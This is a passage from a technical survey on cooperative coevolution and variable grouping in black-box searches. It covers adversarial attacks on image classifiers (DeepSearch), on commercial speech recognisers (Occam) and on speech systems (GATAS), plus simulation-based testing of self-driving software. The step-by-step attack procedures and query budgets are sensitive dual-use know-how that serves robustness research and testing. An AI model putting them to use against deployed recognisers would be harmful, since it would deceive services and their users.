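Suppose x₁ interacts only with x₆, and the algorithm tests it against x₂ to x₉. The full set shows an interaction, so the algorithm tests each half separately. It finds no interaction with x₂ to x₅, but finds one with x₆ to x₉. Two more rounds of halving isolate x₆. This takes seven tests, one fewer than testing the eight variables separately. But with 1,024 other variables, it would take 21 tests instead of 1,024. The algorithm then tests x₁ and x₆ together against the remaining variables, in case x₆ interacts with something else. For n variables, the number of tests grows roughly as n log₂ n.

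Set tests can miss interactions, because those of opposite sign can cancel. If the fitness function contains x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, raising x₂ and x₃ by the same amount leaves the effect of x₁ unchanged, so the algorithm would classify x₁ as interacting with neither. In a network where a pixel interacts with thousands of others, some cancellation seems likely.

### The number of queries for real inputs

The next table applies both counts to inputs from earlier sections.

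| Input | Variables | Testing all pairs | n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving test | 29 | 436 | about 140 |
| MNIST image | 784 | 307,721 | about 7,500 |
| 32 × 32 colour grid | 3,072 | about 4.7 million | about 36,000 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion | about 2.6 million |

The last column leaves out a constant factor. For 905 variables, n log₂ n is about 8,900, but the set-based methods that Tian and colleagues tested on functions of this size used 16,000 to 25,000 evaluations, about 1.8 to 2.8 times as many. At the same ratio, the largest image would need roughly five to seven million queries.

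The attacks in earlier sections were often allowed 10,000 queries per image, and many succeeded with a few hundred. Testing all pairs of variables in a 224 × 224 image would take more than a million times that limit, and recursive grouping would take about 500 times the limit. But testing all pairs in the driving test would take only a third of the 1,300 simulations, provided that repeated runs gave the same result.

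A tester may also have to regroup the pixels for every photograph, because groups that suit one may not suit another. In a network of rectified linear units, the photograph affects which units are close to switching, and therefore which pixels interact.

Ren and colleagues reduce the number of queries by first testing a few pairs of sets to see whether the function is fully separable or not separable at all. In either case, their algorithm can stop early. But if interactions link all the pixels in an image, the correct result is one group containing the whole image, so the search is not divided.

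### False alarms

Differential grouping tests for additive separability, which is a stricter condition than a divided search needs. Suppose a two-class network returns the probability σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at x₁ = 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| Probability at x₁ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Gain from raising x₁ | 0.231 | 0.150 |

The gains differ, so the test indicates an interaction. But raising x₁ helps whatever the value of x₂, so a divided search would have no difficulty. If the tester uses the logit, x₁ + x₂, the test no longer indicates an interaction, because raising x₁ adds exactly 1 in both columns.

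When a network returns only probabilities, subtracting the logarithms of two class probabilities still gives the difference between their logits. With more than two classes, GenAttack's fitness function is not a difference between two logits, because it takes the logarithm of the summed probabilities of all classes other than the target. Pixels can therefore appear to interact even when every logit is additive across pixels.

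For other systems, the tester may not know which transformation would remove the false alarms. Tian and colleagues built eight functions, each with 905 variables in 20 groups, from products, logarithms and square roots. All four versions of differential grouping they tried put every variable into a single group. DG2 used 409,966 evaluations, and the set-based versions used about 5,400.

A less strict test follows the ranking definition from the previous section and checks only the direction of the effect. The probability σ(x₁ + x₂) passes this test. However, Chen and colleagues point out that the test must try many values, can still miss interactions and can also raise false alarms. One of their examples is minimising

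x₁² + x₂² + x₁²x₂²e^(x₁x₂).

Moving x₂ from −2 to 1 lowers this function by 3 when x₁ is 0 and raises it by about 26 when x₁ is 2. The direction changes, so the test indicates an interaction. But the best value of x₂ is 0 in both cases, so the variables are separable.

Chen and colleagues' own method therefore looks for a change in a variable's best value. It first finds that value, then changes other variables and checks whether the old value still beats slightly higher and lower ones. To save queries, it estimates the best value from a polynomial fitted to a few evaluations.

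Tian and colleagues used a related test in their own grouping method, which recovered the correct groups in all eight functions. The method needed between 61,000 and 65,000 evaluations, or about 70 per variable. Even if the number per variable did not grow with the size of the problem, a 224 × 224 colour image would need more than ten million evaluations.

### Noise and decision-only feedback

Each interaction test combines four fitness values, so their random errors add up. If each value has a standard deviation of s, then Δ₂ − Δ₁ has a standard deviation of 2s. Averaging K runs per value reduces this to 2s/√K. For an interaction of size I to be three standard deviations from zero, K must be 36(s/I)². If the noise is as large as the interaction, each point needs 36 runs, and the 436 points for the driving test would take 15,696 simulations, about twelve times the available budget.

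Noise that grows with the fitness causes even more trouble. If the fitness is 1,000 and the noise is 1 per cent, each value is typically off by about 10, which would hide an interaction of size 1. Zhong and Munetomo conclude that difference-based tests fail completely under such noise, because almost every pair of variables appears to interact. They group variables at random instead, because this requires no fitness values.

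Decision-only feedback can make the test miss real interactions and report false ones. Near a correctly classified image, all four queries usually return the same label, so both effects are zero and the pixels appear separable. Near the decision boundary, separable pixels can appear to interact. Suppose the hidden margin is −0.15 + d₁ + d₂, and each pixel can change by +0.1. Neither change alone alters the label, but both together do, so the test indicates an interaction even though the margin is additive.

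A tester could replace the label with the distance to the boundary in a fixed direction. Measuring this distance to one part in a thousand by repeated halving takes about ten queries, and each test needs several such measurements. Even then, the distance is additive only where the boundary is flat.

### Groups that overlap

The methods so far assume that each variable belongs to only one group. In the function (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)², x₂ interacts with both x₁ and x₃, but x₁ and x₃ do not interact with each other. The natural groups, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, therefore overlap. Standard recursive grouping follows the chain of interactions and puts all three variables in one group.

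Convolutional networks can contain long chains of this kind. A 3 × 3 filter combines the pixels in each window, and neighbouring windows overlap. Interactions between nearby pixels can therefore link opposite corners of an image, even if no filter covers both.

One method, RDG3, breaks chains by limiting group size. It stops adding variables once a group exceeds the limit, so the boundaries between groups may fall in the wrong places. Tian and colleagues' method, OEDG, instead tries to find the overlapping groups. It picks a variable at random and groups it with every variable that interacts with it directly. In the example above, starting with x₁ correctly gives {x₁, x₂}, but starting with x₂ gives all three variables. A second stage tests selected members of each group against each other and splits any group that combines several smaller ones.

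Tian and colleagues tested these methods on 36 functions of about 900 variables. In some functions, the groups of variables overlapped in a line or a ring, and in others the overlaps were more complex. Accuracy measures how well a method's groups match the true ones. The printed formula would give 100 per cent to a method that puts every variable in one group, but the researchers report 5 per cent for that result, so the rule they used must have been stricter.

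| Method | Accuracy | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| OEDG | 99.3–100% | 10,066–25,177 |
| RDG3 | 67–91% | 13,881–18,338 |
| DG2 | 100% | 400,961–437,581 |

OEDG was fully accurate on 33 of the 36 functions. In a separate test that varied the overlap, its accuracy fell to 94 per cent on one function with many shared variables.

More accurate groups did not always lead to better search results. Each method had three million evaluations, and the divided searches ran CMA-ES within each group. The same search framework did significantly better with OEDG's groups than with DG2's on 17 functions and about equally well on the other 19. DG2's tests use about 14 per cent of the evaluations, which may explain some of this difference. But on nine of the twelve functions with complex overlaps, RDG3 or another less accurate method got the best results. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty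 of deciding which group should control each shared variable.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues look for groups in which every pair of variables interacts. Their method starts with a table of all pairwise interactions. It takes one variable and all the variables that interact with it, then checks whether those variables also all interact with each other. If they do, the set becomes a group. Otherwise, the method repeats the process within the set. It found the correct groups in all 24 of their 1,000-variable test functions. Producing the table with DG2 takes 500,501 evaluations, on top of the three million they allowed for each search.

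Their experiments also show that a small overlap between groups can make the results much worse. The next table gives the final values for a version of Schwefel's function with 20 groups, where lower is better and the minimum is 0. In the last column, each group shares one variable with the next.

| Search | No shared variables | One shared variable per neighbouring pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 967 million | 1.04 billion |
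| Correct groups | 0.0015 | 81,000 |
| Undivided (MM-ES) | 16,700 | 13,000 |
| Hybrid | 0.0019 | 5,580 |

The search with the correct groups almost reached the minimum when the groups shared no variables. When they shared only 19 of the 1,000 variables, it did worse than an undivided search, even though the groups were still correct.

The hybrid search performed best in the overlapping case. It starts by searching all the variables together, then switches to searching group by group. The more the groups overlap, the larger the share of evaluations it spends on the first stage. When two groups produce different values for a shared variable, it averages them, giving more weight to the group that improved the fitness more. Across the 24 functions, the hybrid was significantly better than the search with the correct groups on 15, similar on seven and worse on two.

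The papers by Ren, Tian, Chen, Zhong and Qiu and their co-authors test learned grouping on mathematical functions with up to 2,000 variables, about a 75th of the number in a 224 × 224 colour image. None of them tests it on the inputs of a neural network. The functions are mostly built from distinct groups of variables, so a correct grouping exists. An image classifier may have no such grouping, and the interactions between its inputs may vary continuously in strength.

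### Blocks of neighbouring pixels

A tester can also group variables by structure known in advance, such as the roles of objects in a driving test or the positions of pixels in an image. This takes no queries. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) divides an image into square blocks and changes each block as a unit. It is a form of fuzzing, which repeatedly alters an input and uses the results to choose further changes. It has no population and is not an evolutionary algorithm.

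DeepSearch searches within an L∞ limit in four steps:

1. It sets every pixel value to the lowest level that the limit allows.
2. It tries raising each block to its highest allowed level and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error.
3. It tests the combined image, and stops if the label is wrong.
4. If a full pass over the blocks produces no adversarial example, it splits each block into four and makes another pass.

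In cooperative coevolution, pixels in the same group can take different values, but all the pixels in one of these blocks move in the same direction. A block therefore works like a cell in a coarse grid, except that DeepSearch can make the grid finer when the coarse version fails. DeepSearch also evaluates the change to each block separately before combining the changes, as in the parallel updates described earlier. This is reliable only if the blocks interact weakly. Zhang and colleagues justify the separate evaluation by arguing that a network is nearly linear within a small L∞ limit.

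They tested the effect of the starting block size with a limit of 8/255 and 1,000 images per data set. The table gives the average number of queries for successful searches on CIFAR-10. The defended network had been trained on adversarial examples.

| First block size | Undefended network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 462 | 2,292 |
| 2 × 2 | 301 | 1,156 |
| 4 × 4 | 247 | 963 |
| 8 × 8 | 255 | 935 |
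| 16 × 16 | 259 | 946 |

Blocks of 4 × 4 pixels roughly halved the number of queries, and larger blocks made little further difference. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent for the undefended network and between 47 and 48 per cent for the defended one. Even with single pixels, the search needed only 462 queries on average for the undefended network, so it typically succeeded after trying a small part of the image's 3,072 values.

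On ImageNet, DeepSearch started with blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and was limited to 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 99.3 per cent of images, using an average of 561 queries and a median of 196. The strongest competitor, an earlier method that also splits blocks, succeeded on 98.3 per cent, with an average of 660 and a median of 241. These 2019 results are for an undefended Inception-v3 network, so they are mainly of historical interest.

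Zhang and colleagues' formula gives about 262 blocks for the first pass over an Inception-v3 image. The median search therefore ended before DeepSearch had split any blocks, and splitting mattered mainly for the harder images. Complete passes with blocks of 32, 16 and 8 pixels on a side use about 5,500 of the 10,000 queries in the budget, and the rest cover only about a quarter of the 4 × 4 blocks. At this budget, the algorithm cannot find failures that require finer patterns, although it could in principle reach single pixels.

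## A divided search against speech recognition

A short recording can contain nearly 100,000 audio samples, so a divided search against speech recognition has many more variables to handle than most benchmark functions have. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) presented Occam, which uses cooperative coevolution to alter a recording, such as a song, until the recogniser transcribes it as a chosen phrase. Occam adapts CC-CMA-ES, an earlier algorithm that divides the variables into groups and runs CMA-ES within each group.

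### Searching with only the final transcription

Many commercial services return a transcription and no score, so Occam cannot use a margin as its fitness. It minimises this function instead:

L(x) = the distance from x to the original recording, if the transcription is the target phrase

L(x) = infinity, otherwise.

The function L is discontinuous because it becomes infinite just outside the region where the recogniser returns the target phrase. All candidates outside that region score the same, so selection cannot rank them, as in any decision-only search. The same problem remains if success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, as *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) does when a voice authentication system returns only a label.

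Occam therefore starts from audio that already gets the result the attacker wants and moves towards the original, as Brendel and colleagues' boundary attack does with images. It starts from a synthetic voice speaking the target phrase when attacking a speech recogniser, and from a recording of the target speaker when attacking a speaker recognition system.

### One cycle of Occam

Each cycle has six steps:

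1. Occam moves the current recording along a straight line towards the original until it reaches the boundary, which it locates by repeated halving with 15 queries.
2. It chooses a grouping rule and a number of groups, m, and divides the audio samples accordingly.
3. For one group, it moves the current values a fraction μ of the way towards the original and adds normally distributed noise.
4. It completes the candidate with the current recording's values for all the other groups.
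5. It accepts the candidate if the recogniser still returns the target phrase and the recording is closer to the original.
6. After each success, it updates the group's covariance matrix to favour directions that have worked. It tries 30 candidates, then moves on to the next group.

Each group has only one parent and one child at a time, as in the simple algorithms that Jansen and Wiegand analysed. The current recording serves as the context vector, and Occam updates the groups in turn.

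An invented recording of four samples shows how acceptance works. The table lists each candidate's differences from the original. Suppose the recogniser returns the target phrase whenever the first two differences add up to at least 4. Group A holds the first two samples, group B holds the last two, and μ is 0.1.

| Step | Differences from the original | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
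| Synthetic speech | (4, 4, 2, 2) | 40 | Starting point |
| Move to the boundary | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 10 | Accepted |
| Change group B | (2, 2, 0.9, 0.8) | 9.45 | Accepted |
| Change group A | (1.9, 1.7, 0.9, 0.8) | 7.95 | Rejected: target phrase lost |
| Change group A again | (2.1, 2.0, 0.9, 0.8) | 9.86 | Rejected: farther away |

The last candidate doesn't need a query because Occam can calculate the distance. Here the transcription doesn't depend on group B, so those samples can return fully to their original values. This reduces the squared distance to 8, compared with 10 for the straight line alone.

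The pull towards the original comes from *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019), whose attack does not divide the variables. With many variables, a random step is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original, so it usually increases the distance. Dong and colleagues prove that, without the pull and with a fixed amount of noise per variable, the probability that a step is an improvement falls at least as fast as 1/n², where n is the number of variables.

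Too strong a pull would lose the target phrase. Occam multiplies μ by 1.5 after each success and divides it by the fourth root of 1.5 after each failure, so μ stays steady when one candidate in five succeeds.

### How Occam groups the audio samples

Occam chooses among four grouping rules. Static grouping keeps the same groups to preserve information about time, while random grouping draws new groups. The other two rules use the variances that CMA-ES has learned for each sample. Min-variance grouping puts samples with similar variances together, and max-variance grouping mixes samples with high and low variances.

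The first choice is random. After each cycle, Occam records a reward r for the rule it used, equal to the relative fall in distance divided by the number of groups. The probability of choosing rule j next is

exp(r_j) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)).

As printed, this formula barely favours the better rules, so Occam chooses almost evenly among the four, whatever their past performance. Suppose one rule shortens the distance by 10 per cent in a cycle with ten groups and the others have no reward yet. Its reward is 0.01, which raises its probability of being chosen from 25 to 25.2 per cent. The largest possible reward, 1, would raise it to only 48 per cent.

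The number of groups, m, responds more strongly. It starts at 1, so the first cycle is undivided. Occam then tests half and twice the current number by optimising one group of the size each would produce. For example, if a cycle with four groups shortens the distance by 4 per cent, the average gain is 1 per cent per group. If one of two larger groups gains 0.6 per cent and one of eight smaller groups gains 1.5 per cent, the next cycle uses eight groups.

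If every group also gets 30 candidates in these tests, the algorithm is in effect comparing progress per query. But it keeps the result of a successful test until the number of groups changes. Because progress usually slows as a search continues, an old result can eventually beat the current one and trigger a change, even if the other size is no longer better.

A full cycle with m groups takes 15 + 30m queries if every candidate counts as one. Not counting the tests of other sizes, 30,000 queries allow about 95 cycles with ten groups, nine with 100 groups, and less than one with 1,000. Occam must therefore divide a recording of 100,000 samples into large groups to visit each one more than a few times. Zheng and colleagues don't report which rules or numbers of groups their searches used, so it is unclear how finely Occam divided the recordings.

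### Results

The main experiment used ten recordings for each of five commercial speech-to-text services. Each search had 30,000 queries, or 10,000 for Google's service. Zheng and colleagues measured quality by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original recording with the power of the change made to it. An increase of 10 decibels (dB) means one-tenth the noise power.

The next table gives the average ratios from this experiment and three others. The undivided CMA-ES attack is Dong and colleagues' method, adapted to audio.

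| Attack | Speech-to-text services | Speaker recognition services | DeepSpeech | Speech-to-text, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occam | 14.37 dB | 14.07 dB | 12.65 dB | 32.36 dB |
| Undivided CMA-ES | 7.11 dB | 8.05 dB | 0.85 dB | 31.03 dB |
| Boundary attack | 8.53 dB | 7.87 dB | 5.41 dB | 24.55 dB |
| Differential evolution | 6.37 dB | 4.52 dB | −0.73 dB | 17.90 dB |

In the main experiment, Occam beat undivided CMA-ES by 7.26 dB, which means it added about 5.3 times less noise power. Its noise had about 4 per cent of the original audio's power, compared with about 19 per cent for undivided CMA-ES. Occam led on all five services, by 4.1 to 10.6 dB.

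Individual results varied much more. In a separate test of 60 target phrases on one service, Occam's ratios averaged 17.27 dB but ranged from about 9 to 38 dB, so an average over ten recordings is imprecise.

All four attacks have a success rate of 100 per cent, but the rate is of little use for judging them because they start with audio that already succeeds and never accept a candidate that fails. *MixedTruth* (2026) shows that such a rate can be misleading. In its decision-only attack on a detector of synthetic audio, nearly all recordings reached the target label within 100 queries, but only 0.13 per cent also met the validity requirements, such as preserving the speech content and the speaker's identity. That share rose to only 9.75 per cent after 5,000 queries.

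Zheng and colleagues played Occam's recordings to 30 volunteers at different noise levels. At 14 dB, 37 per cent heard talking, and 7 per cent recognised more than half of the hidden phrase after two listens. At 8 dB, the figures were 85 and 31 per cent. Occam's lead therefore makes an audible difference, but many of its recordings still sound suspicious.

DeepSpeech is an open-source recogniser, so the researchers could also test attacks that use its scores. Two such attacks reached about 18.5 dB, roughly 6 dB better than Occam, but one succeeded on only 10 per cent of recordings and the other on 63 per cent. The decision-only attacks had 200,000 queries per recording, or 100,000 for songs.

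### Did division cause the gain?

Zheng and colleagues attribute Occam's lead to cooperative coevolution, but they do not report, in the main text or the appendices, a test of Occam with division switched off and everything else unchanged. Occam and the undivided attack differ in several ways besides division.

In the original version of the undivided attack, Dong and colleagues generated noise for face images on a coarse grid and enlarged it by bilinear interpolation, which reduced the number of variables from 37,632 to 6,075. Zheng and colleagues removed this step because bilinear interpolation works in two dimensions and audio has only one.

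Dong and colleagues' results suggest how much this could matter. After 10,000 queries in their face verification tests, the version without the coarse grid had 4.3 to 5.0 times the squared error of the full method. This is close to the factor of 5.3 between Occam and the undivided attack.

The grid may help less with audio. A one-dimensional version would be easy to build, but keeping one sample in six at 16 kHz would exclude changes above about 1.3 kHz, and many consonants depend on higher frequencies. The face results therefore show only that the missing step could account for most of the gap.

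Other evidence suggests that the undivided attack worked less well on audio than on faces. Compared with the boundary attack, it produced four to seven times less squared error on faces, even without the grid, but about 1.4 times more noise power on speech-to-text services.

One possible reason is the step size. Dong and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01 times the distance D from the original. Zheng and colleagues cite them as the source for Occam's value but give it as 0.001 times D, and they don't report the value they used for the undivided attack.

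The difference would matter greatly for a long recording. Dong and colleagues' method changes a twentieth of the variables in each step, or 5,000 of 100,000 samples. With the larger setting, the noise is about 0.01 × √5,000 × D long, or 0.71D. The noise is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original, so the pull toward the original must cover at least 29 per cent of the remaining distance to bring the candidate closer. A jump that large would often lose the target phrase. With the smaller setting, a pull of 0.25 per cent is enough.

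This partial updating also makes the "undivided" attack resemble a divided one. In each step, it adds noise to a new selection of samples, favouring those with larger learned variances. Selecting coordinates this way reduced the squared error by 25 to 32 per cent in the face tests without the grid. The speech experiment therefore compares two ways of changing part of an input, though the undivided attack applies its pull to every sample at once.

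Occam may also benefit from repeatedly moving to the boundary, a step that an undivided search could use too. Dong and colleagues' algorithm approaches the original only through its gradual pull, whereas Occam uses 15 queries per cycle to find the closest successful point on the straight line to it. Halving the distance to the original raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB.

Learned dependencies between samples probably explain little of the gain. Zheng and colleagues say that CMA-ES learns these dependencies, but they also say that its covariance matrix can be simplified to a diagonal one, which can't represent them. They seem unlikely to have used a full matrix, because Occam starts with a single group, and a full matrix for 100,000 samples would have about five billion distinct entries.

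Occam also learns its covariance matrix slowly, because each successful step replaces only 0.1 per cent of the old matrix. If one candidate in five succeeds over 30,000 queries, ten equal groups get about 600 successes each. The starting matrix would then keep 55 per cent of the weight, or 94 per cent with 100 groups. Even in Dong and colleagues' undivided search, adapting the diagonal reduced the error by only 4 to 10 per cent.

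In the untargeted test, where any wrong transcription counted as a success, Occam beat the undivided attack by only 1.3 dB. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this problem was easy enough to solve without division. But each search had only 200 queries, so Occam had little chance to divide the recording. Its first cycle uses one group and takes 45 queries. If each test of another group size takes 30 queries, Occam could complete at most one more cycle, with two groups, before running out of queries.

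This result suggests that Occam's other features gave it no large advantage in a short search, which is weak evidence that division caused its lead in the targeted tests. The other features could matter more over thousands of queries.

Division may well help with speech, because different parts of a recording can tolerate different changes. The search might be able to restore a group that covers a pause to the original audio without affecting the transcription, but not a group that covers a key consonant. Comparing Occam with a version that fixes m at 1 and keeps the same step size and moves to the boundary would measure this benefit. Comparing consecutive groups with random ones would show whether the choice of grouping matters.

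### Defences and later audio attacks

Simple audio processing can stop Occam's recordings from working. In tests on ten recordings that had fooled one speech-to-text service, only two still fooled it after each sample was averaged with its two neighbours. None did after averaging over seven samples, or after the sampling rate was reduced from 16 to 12 kHz and then restored. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attack can compensate for the change in sampling rate if the tester knows the rate.

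A fourth defence transcribes part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcription. It distinguished all of Occam's recordings from natural speech. The hidden phrase apparently depends on the whole recording, so cutting the recording changes the transcription.

This fragility results partly from the objective. Occam minimises the distance to the original, so it ends close to the boundary, where a small change can lose the target phrase. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ALIF* that updating the recogniser can have the same effect. Their attack alters the internal features of a speech synthesiser and needs about 35 queries on average, but it aims to produce garbled audio that people can't understand, whereas Occam tries to preserve an ordinary recording.

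Occam's 2021 noise levels are also out of date. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 21.91 dB on four online services. Its method computes gradients on substitute models and sends no queries to the tested service while generating the audio. The recordings and services differ from those of Zheng and colleagues, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

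The overview *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) describes evolutionary attacks on speech recognisers as strong but still needing many queries. Cooperative coevolution does not seem to have become common in this field. Recent work has mostly changed what the search varies instead of dividing the waveform. *ERIS* (2025) evolves mixtures of speech and everyday background sounds to test audio language models, treating each mixture as a whole. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes learned speech features and converts them back to audio, because defences increasingly counter noise added directly to the waveform.

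In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested the effect of this choice with an undivided evolutionary algorithm. Their method, GATAS, alters the features that a speech synthesiser uses for each phoneme, a basic unit of speech sound. Each phoneme has 512 features, but the search varies only one number per phoneme, which sets how far that phoneme's features move towards random values. For a sentence of 30 phonemes, this reduces the number of variables from 15,360 to 30.

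They ran the same algorithm on waveforms, mixing the original audio with random noise. Both searches had access only to the final transcriptions from Whisper tiny, a small speech recogniser, and could make up to 10,000 queries for each of 100 sentences. Ten listeners rated a sample of the recordings from 1 to 5.

| | GATAS | Waveform search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription changed | 98% | 99% |
| Average queries | 5,067 | 7,039 |
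| Audio quality | 4.81 | 1.24 |
| Coherence of the speech | 3.86 | 1.33 |

GATAS recordings sounded almost normal compared with unaltered synthetic speech, which scored 4.92 for quality and 4.01 for coherence. The waveform search could only mix in noise, so the poor quality of its recordings doesn't show that every waveform search would do as badly.

GATAS may also count some correct transcriptions as failures. If changing a phoneme makes the synthesiser produce "night" instead of "light", a recogniser that returns "night" is correct. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues asked listeners about audio quality and coherence but did not ask which words they heard, so the 98 per cent is an upper limit on the share of real recognition errors.

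## Two populations for testing self-driving systems

Testers can divide the variables of a driving test by role. For example, some describe the street and others describe what the car's software detects there. Researchers at the University of Ottawa and their partners built three methods, MLCSHE, CoCoMEGA and CoCoMagic, that divide the variables this way between two subpopulations. They tested all three in the CARLA simulator.

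### Scenarios and detector outputs

MLCSHE is the method behind the 29-variable driving test in earlier sections. Sharifi and colleagues used it on Pylot, an open-source automated driving system. Normally, a neural network in Pylot detects obstacles in camera images, and other software predicts their movements, plans a path and controls the car. MLCSHE replaces the network's output with detections generated by the search.

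One subpopulation holds scenarios, and the other holds sequences of detector outputs. A scenario sets the road's curve and length, the start and end points, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather. An output sequence describes up to two obstacles. Each obstacle has a label (pedestrian or vehicle), the times at which detection starts and ends, and the four edges of its bounding box at both times. Linear interpolation gives the boxes between those times. In early trials, the search generated every box, and the obstacles moved with no consistent direction.

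A scenario and an output sequence together form a complete candidate. The candidate fails if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front at any moment of the simulation. If the output sequence leaves out a vehicle waiting at a traffic light, the car may drive into that vehicle, but the same omission has no effect in a scenario with an empty road.

A harmful output sequence found this way means that if a detector reported these boxes in this scenario, the car would come too close. There may be no real image that would make any detector report them. Sharifi and colleagues accept this because they want results that apply to any detector, including future versions. They aim to build a safety monitor that recognises dangerous combinations while the car is driving and switches to a fallback, such as stopping on the shoulder. They argue that impossible outputs do no harm because the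 monitor will never encounter them.

That is reasonable for a monitor, although the search may waste simulations on such outputs. The number of failures does not measure how often Pylot's own detector is wrong. To show that the detector can cause one of these accidents, a tester would still have to find camera images that make it produce the harmful output.

### A probabilistic hazard boundary

A *hazard boundary* separates safe conditions from unsafe ones. MLCSHE defines it by the share of candidates that fail within a small region, rather than as a sharp line, because repeated runs of a test can differ and similar detector outputs can lead to very different driving. The boundary lies where this share is close to a threshold p, which the tester sets and which was 10 per cent in the experiments.

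To estimate this rate around a candidate, the algorithm takes all the candidates it has already simulated within a distance δ and calculates the share that failed. It then computes a Wilson confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the interval runs from L to U, the fitness is

max(|U − p|, |L − p|) / max(p, 1 − p).

Lower fitness values are better. Suppose the algorithm has tested ten candidates in the region and one failed. The estimated failure rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 40 per cent, so the fitness is 0.34. With ten failures among 100 candidates, the interval narrows to about 6 to 17 per cent and the fitness falls to 0.08. A candidate's fitness can therefore improve just because the search has tested more points near it.

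MLCSHE keeps every simulated pair in an archive, which supplies the data for these estimates. Each subpopulation also has an archive of at most three collaborators. The fittest member enters first, followed by randomly chosen members that are at least 0.4 away from those already in the archive, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the selection in iCCEA, choosing collaborators this way takes no extra simulations. Each scenario runs with every output sequence in the collaborator archive, and each output sequence runs with every archived scenario. Each scenario or output sequence keeps its best joint score. In the first generation, the collaborator archives instead contain the whole subpopulations of ten, so the algorithm simulates all 100 pairs.

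### Coverage and precision

Sharifi and colleagues compared MLCSHE with the random search and genetic algorithm from the first section, running each method ten times on the same budget of 1,300 simulations. They counted candidates that had fitness below a boundary threshold and were more than a set distance apart. The table gives average counts for a distance of 0.1. The second column gives the minimum number of tested candidates a region must contain for any point in it to qualify, calculated from the fitness formula at 95 per cent confidence.

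| Boundary threshold | Tested candidates needed nearby | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,260 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | about 470 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 165 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 35 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.15 | 13 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

At a threshold of 0.10, MLCSHE found 2.5 times as many boundary cases as the genetic algorithm. At 0.03, it found none, while the genetic algorithm found 12. A case at this stricter threshold needs about 470 tested candidates around it, more than a third of the budget. The budget therefore allows at most two separate regions of that size, so the genetic algorithm's 12 cases must share many of their neighbours. When Sharifi and colleagues required a distance of 0.3 between cases, the count fell to 1.5.

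The genetic algorithm therefore measured the boundary more precisely in a small area, while MLCSHE located it roughly in many places. A safety monitor needs broad coverage because a car can encounter many conditions. But these estimates are so rough that, at a threshold of 0.10, the interval for the local failure rate can run from 1 to 19 per cent.

The larger leads at 0.15 and 0.20 are weaker evidence because, at these thresholds, a candidate can count as a boundary case even though no failure has occurred near it. For example, if a region contains 13 tested candidates and none failed, the interval runs from 0 to 23 per cent and the fitness is 0.14. A threshold of 0.10 requires at least two failures.

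At 0.05, MLCSHE and the genetic algorithm found nearly the same number of cases when cases had to be 0.1 apart. When the distance was 0.2, MLCSHE found 19.4 cases on average and the genetic algorithm found 9.2. The paper describes this difference as significant, but the p-value of 0.049 is above the paper's own limit of 0.01. The results at 0.10 are much clearer, with p-values below 0.001 at all three distances.

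It is uncertain how much of MLCSHE's lead came from dividing the variables, because the two algorithms also had different settings.

| Setting | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 | two subpopulations of 10 |
| Mutation rate | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Crossover rate | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Source of the settings | recommended values | tuning on two benchmark problems |

If the genetic algorithm's mutation rate applies separately to each of the 29 variables, about three-quarters of its children receive no mutation. This could explain why the algorithm settled in a small area and soon stopped finding new cases, while MLCSHE was still finding them when the budget ran out. Sharifi and colleagues say that a higher rate could make the genetic algorithm behave like random search, and that preliminary tests confirmed this. They set MLCSHE's rate high to compensate for the archived members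 that pass unchanged into the next generation. But MLCSHE's archives also have a rule that keeps collaborators apart, which the genetic algorithm lacked. A fair test of whether dividing the search helps would give the genetic algorithm a similar rule and tune both methods equally.

### Metamorphic tests

Checking that a car keeps a minimum distance from other vehicles detects only one kind of unsafe driving. For example, a car that brakes sharply for a vehicle far ahead keeps its distance from that vehicle, but another car may hit it from behind. Writing down the correct behaviour for every street scene is impractical. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this by comparing two related runs. For instance, a program that computes sines should return the same value for x and x + 2π, so a tester can check that the two results match without knowing the correct value. Such a rule, called a *metamorphic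 relation*, specifies a change to the input and the expected effect on the output.

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to driving with a method called CoCoMEGA. It evolves one subpopulation of source scenarios and another of perturbations, which are lists of changes such as adding a pedestrian or turning sunshine into rain. The simulator runs the source scenario with and without the changes, and the fitness measures how badly the car breaks the expected relation between the two runs.

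One relation requires the car to slow down by at least 20 per cent when a pedestrian appears in front of it. At matching moments of the two runs, the violation is

changed speed − 0.8 × original speed.

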